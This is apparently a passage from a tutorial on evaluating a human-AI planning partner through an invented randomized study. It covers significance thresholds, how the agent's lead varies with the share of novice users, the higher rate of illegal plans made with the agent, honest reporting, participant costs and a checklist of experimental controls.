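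*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, p < 0.005, partly because early studies set precedents. The p-value is 0.0051 for novices and 0.016 for experts. Both are below 0.05, even after correcting for two comparisons, but neither is below 0.005. The novices' result misses the stricter threshold by only 0.0001, so the exact p-value is more informative than the word "significant".

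There is stronger evidence that the agent's advantage depends on who it works with. The two differences are 13 points apart (95% interval 6.1 to 19.9, p ≈ 0.0002), which easily meets the stricter threshold.

If a share w of the users are novices, the agent's average lead over the human expert is

7w − 6(1 − w) = 13w − 6

The two partners are even when novices make up 46% of users, but this figure is very uncertain. The agent's lead is statistically significant only if novices are more than about 76% of users, and the human expert's lead only if novices are less than about 13%. Between those shares, the study doesn't show which partner would be better for the company as a whole.

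The agent also plans slightly better alone than the human experts, 74 against 70, though that difference could be due to chance. Better planning might explain part of its lead with novices, but not why it falls behind with experts. Two human experts together score 12 points more than one alone, while an expert and the agent score only 2 points more than the agent alone. The developers should therefore look at how the agent works with experts rather than at how well it plans.

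A novice does 18 points better with the agent than alone, but the pair still scores 6 points less than the agent alone. Whether the company should leave the novice out depends on where the novice's information comes from. If the orders are already in a database, the company can give them to the agent and expect a score of about 74. If the novice learns about the orders from phone calls with customers, the agent can't get that score without the novice's help.

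### Two findings that narrow the claim

On the held-out tasks, the agent's lead with novices is only 1 point. The interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9, so the verdict is "undecided" because a deficit of more than 3 points is still possible.

The lead shrank by 6 points, but chance could account for the whole change. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the change is about 3.5 points, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9. This isn't enough to conclude that the agent has learned one kind of route and can't cope with another. The evaluator has evidence of a lead on familiar tasks and no clear evidence either way on new ones.

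The other finding is that novices have more total failures with the agent than with the human expert on the familiar tasks. With the agent, 24 of their 200 plans (12%) break a legal limit, compared with 8 of 200 (4%) with the expert. If all the plans were independent, the interval for the difference would be 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. Each novice made two plans with each partner, so the actual interval may be somewhat wider.

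Failed plans already count as zero in the averages. Among the plans that don't fail, the agent's average is 68/0.88 ≈ 77 and the human expert's is 61/0.96 ≈ 64. The agent usually helps novices make much better plans than the human expert does, but plans made with the agent fail three times as often.

A score of zero may be too generous if an illegal plan could cost the company a fine or a driver's life. Suppose that each failure costs a further k points. The agent's lead becomes

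(68 − 0.12k) − (61 − 0.04k) = 7 − 0.08k

which reaches zero at k ≈ 88. If a failed plan is worse for the company than a score of −88 would be, the human expert is the better partner even for novices. The company could have a program check every plan before the vans leave. It should then test the agent again with that check in place, because people may read plans less carefully once they rely on the program.

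### What the evaluator may publish

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for reporting a result. It asks for the people and the task, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison, the period studied, and the limits beyond which the result needs more evidence. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research, but the template is a good way to catch exaggeration. The evaluator may write:

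In a single session, newcomers to delivery planning made better single-depot plans with the agent than with an experienced human planner, by 7 points out of 100 (95% interval 2.1 to 11.9). However, more of the plans made with the agent broke a legal limit (12% against 4%). It was not clear that newcomers also made better two-depot plans with the agent, and experienced planners did better with a human partner.

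For expert participants, human partners were better than the AI, so the headline "AI beats human experts as a planning partner" would be misleading. Calling the AI "superhuman" would be wrong even for novices, because the human partners were experienced planners but not the best available.

The estimate of 7 points may also be too high. According to the same guidelines, repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. If that happened here, the lead would be about 3 points, and a study of this size would probably miss it.

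### What the participants cost

Participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* received $11 each for a session with a median length of 34 minutes, an average of $19.46 an hour. In the invented study, novices make ten plans in about two hours, including instructions, and experts make six in about 75 minutes.

The human partners spend 100 hours planning with participants, and the estimate includes another 100 hours for waiting. Professional planners are unlikely to work for $19.46 an hour, so the estimate uses $50 an hour for them. Novices also earn a cent per point, or about $6 per person.

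| | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices | 200 | $19.46 | $3,892 |
| Novices' bonuses | | | $600 |
| Recruitment fee for the novices | | | $1,497 |
| 100 experts | 125 | $50 | $6,250 |
| 20 human partners | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$22,239** |

The fee comes from Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, which lists a charge for universities and non-profit organisations of one third of participants' pay, including bonuses. Companies pay about 43%, which would add $428. The total excludes staff time, software and the cost of running the agent.

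The human partners account for 45% of the total cost, which helps explain why so many studies don't include them. Meeting the stricter threshold of p < 0.005 with the same 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference would take about 70% more people and cost about $38,000.

The novices' pay of $19.46 may be too low for a two-hour session. Prolific cites research suggesting a practical minimum of about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for studies of 30 minutes. Below that, a study tends to attract a narrower group of people.

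Some participants will also leave. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where participants earned £12.50 an hour for about 24 minutes, 40 of 250 submissions were returned, timed out or rejected. At that rate, the evaluator would have to recruit about 119 novices to end up with 100. Prolific doesn't charge for people who give up or run out of time, but the evaluator still has to pay their human partner.

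### What to control

| What to control | Error it prevents | Sign that the evaluator missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of users | Presenting one group's result as everyone's | The verdict changes with the share of novices |
| A human partner in the same role | Comparing the agent with people who did a different task | The human score comes from another study or website |
| The number of human partners | Mistaking one person's skill for human level | One or two people did most of the work |
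| The need for coordination | Rewarding an agent that works alone | The score barely falls when one side does nothing |
| Solo scores with all the information | Mistaking planning skill for teamwork | Nobody knows how well the agent does alone |
| The order of partners | Mistaking practice for a better partner | Scores are higher with whichever partner comes last |
| The interface and rules | Giving one partner an unfair advantage | The records contain moves that only one partner could make |
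| What people know about their partner | Mistaking a reaction to the label for a difference in ability | The gap changes when the label does |
| Outside help | Measuring a different chatbot | Novices working alone paste in long, polished plans |
| The agent's version | Averaging two different agents | Scores jump on the day of an update |
| New kinds of task | Mistaking familiarity for general skill | All the test tasks resemble the training tasks |
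| People who leave | Losing the worst sessions from the average | More people quit with one partner than with the other |
| The unit of analysis | Treating many plans by a few people as many people | The p-values are tiny although the study is small |
| Total failures | Hiding rare disasters behind good averages | The results give only a mean |
| The measure, margin and exclusions | Choosing whichever result looks best | The published analysis differs from the registered plan |
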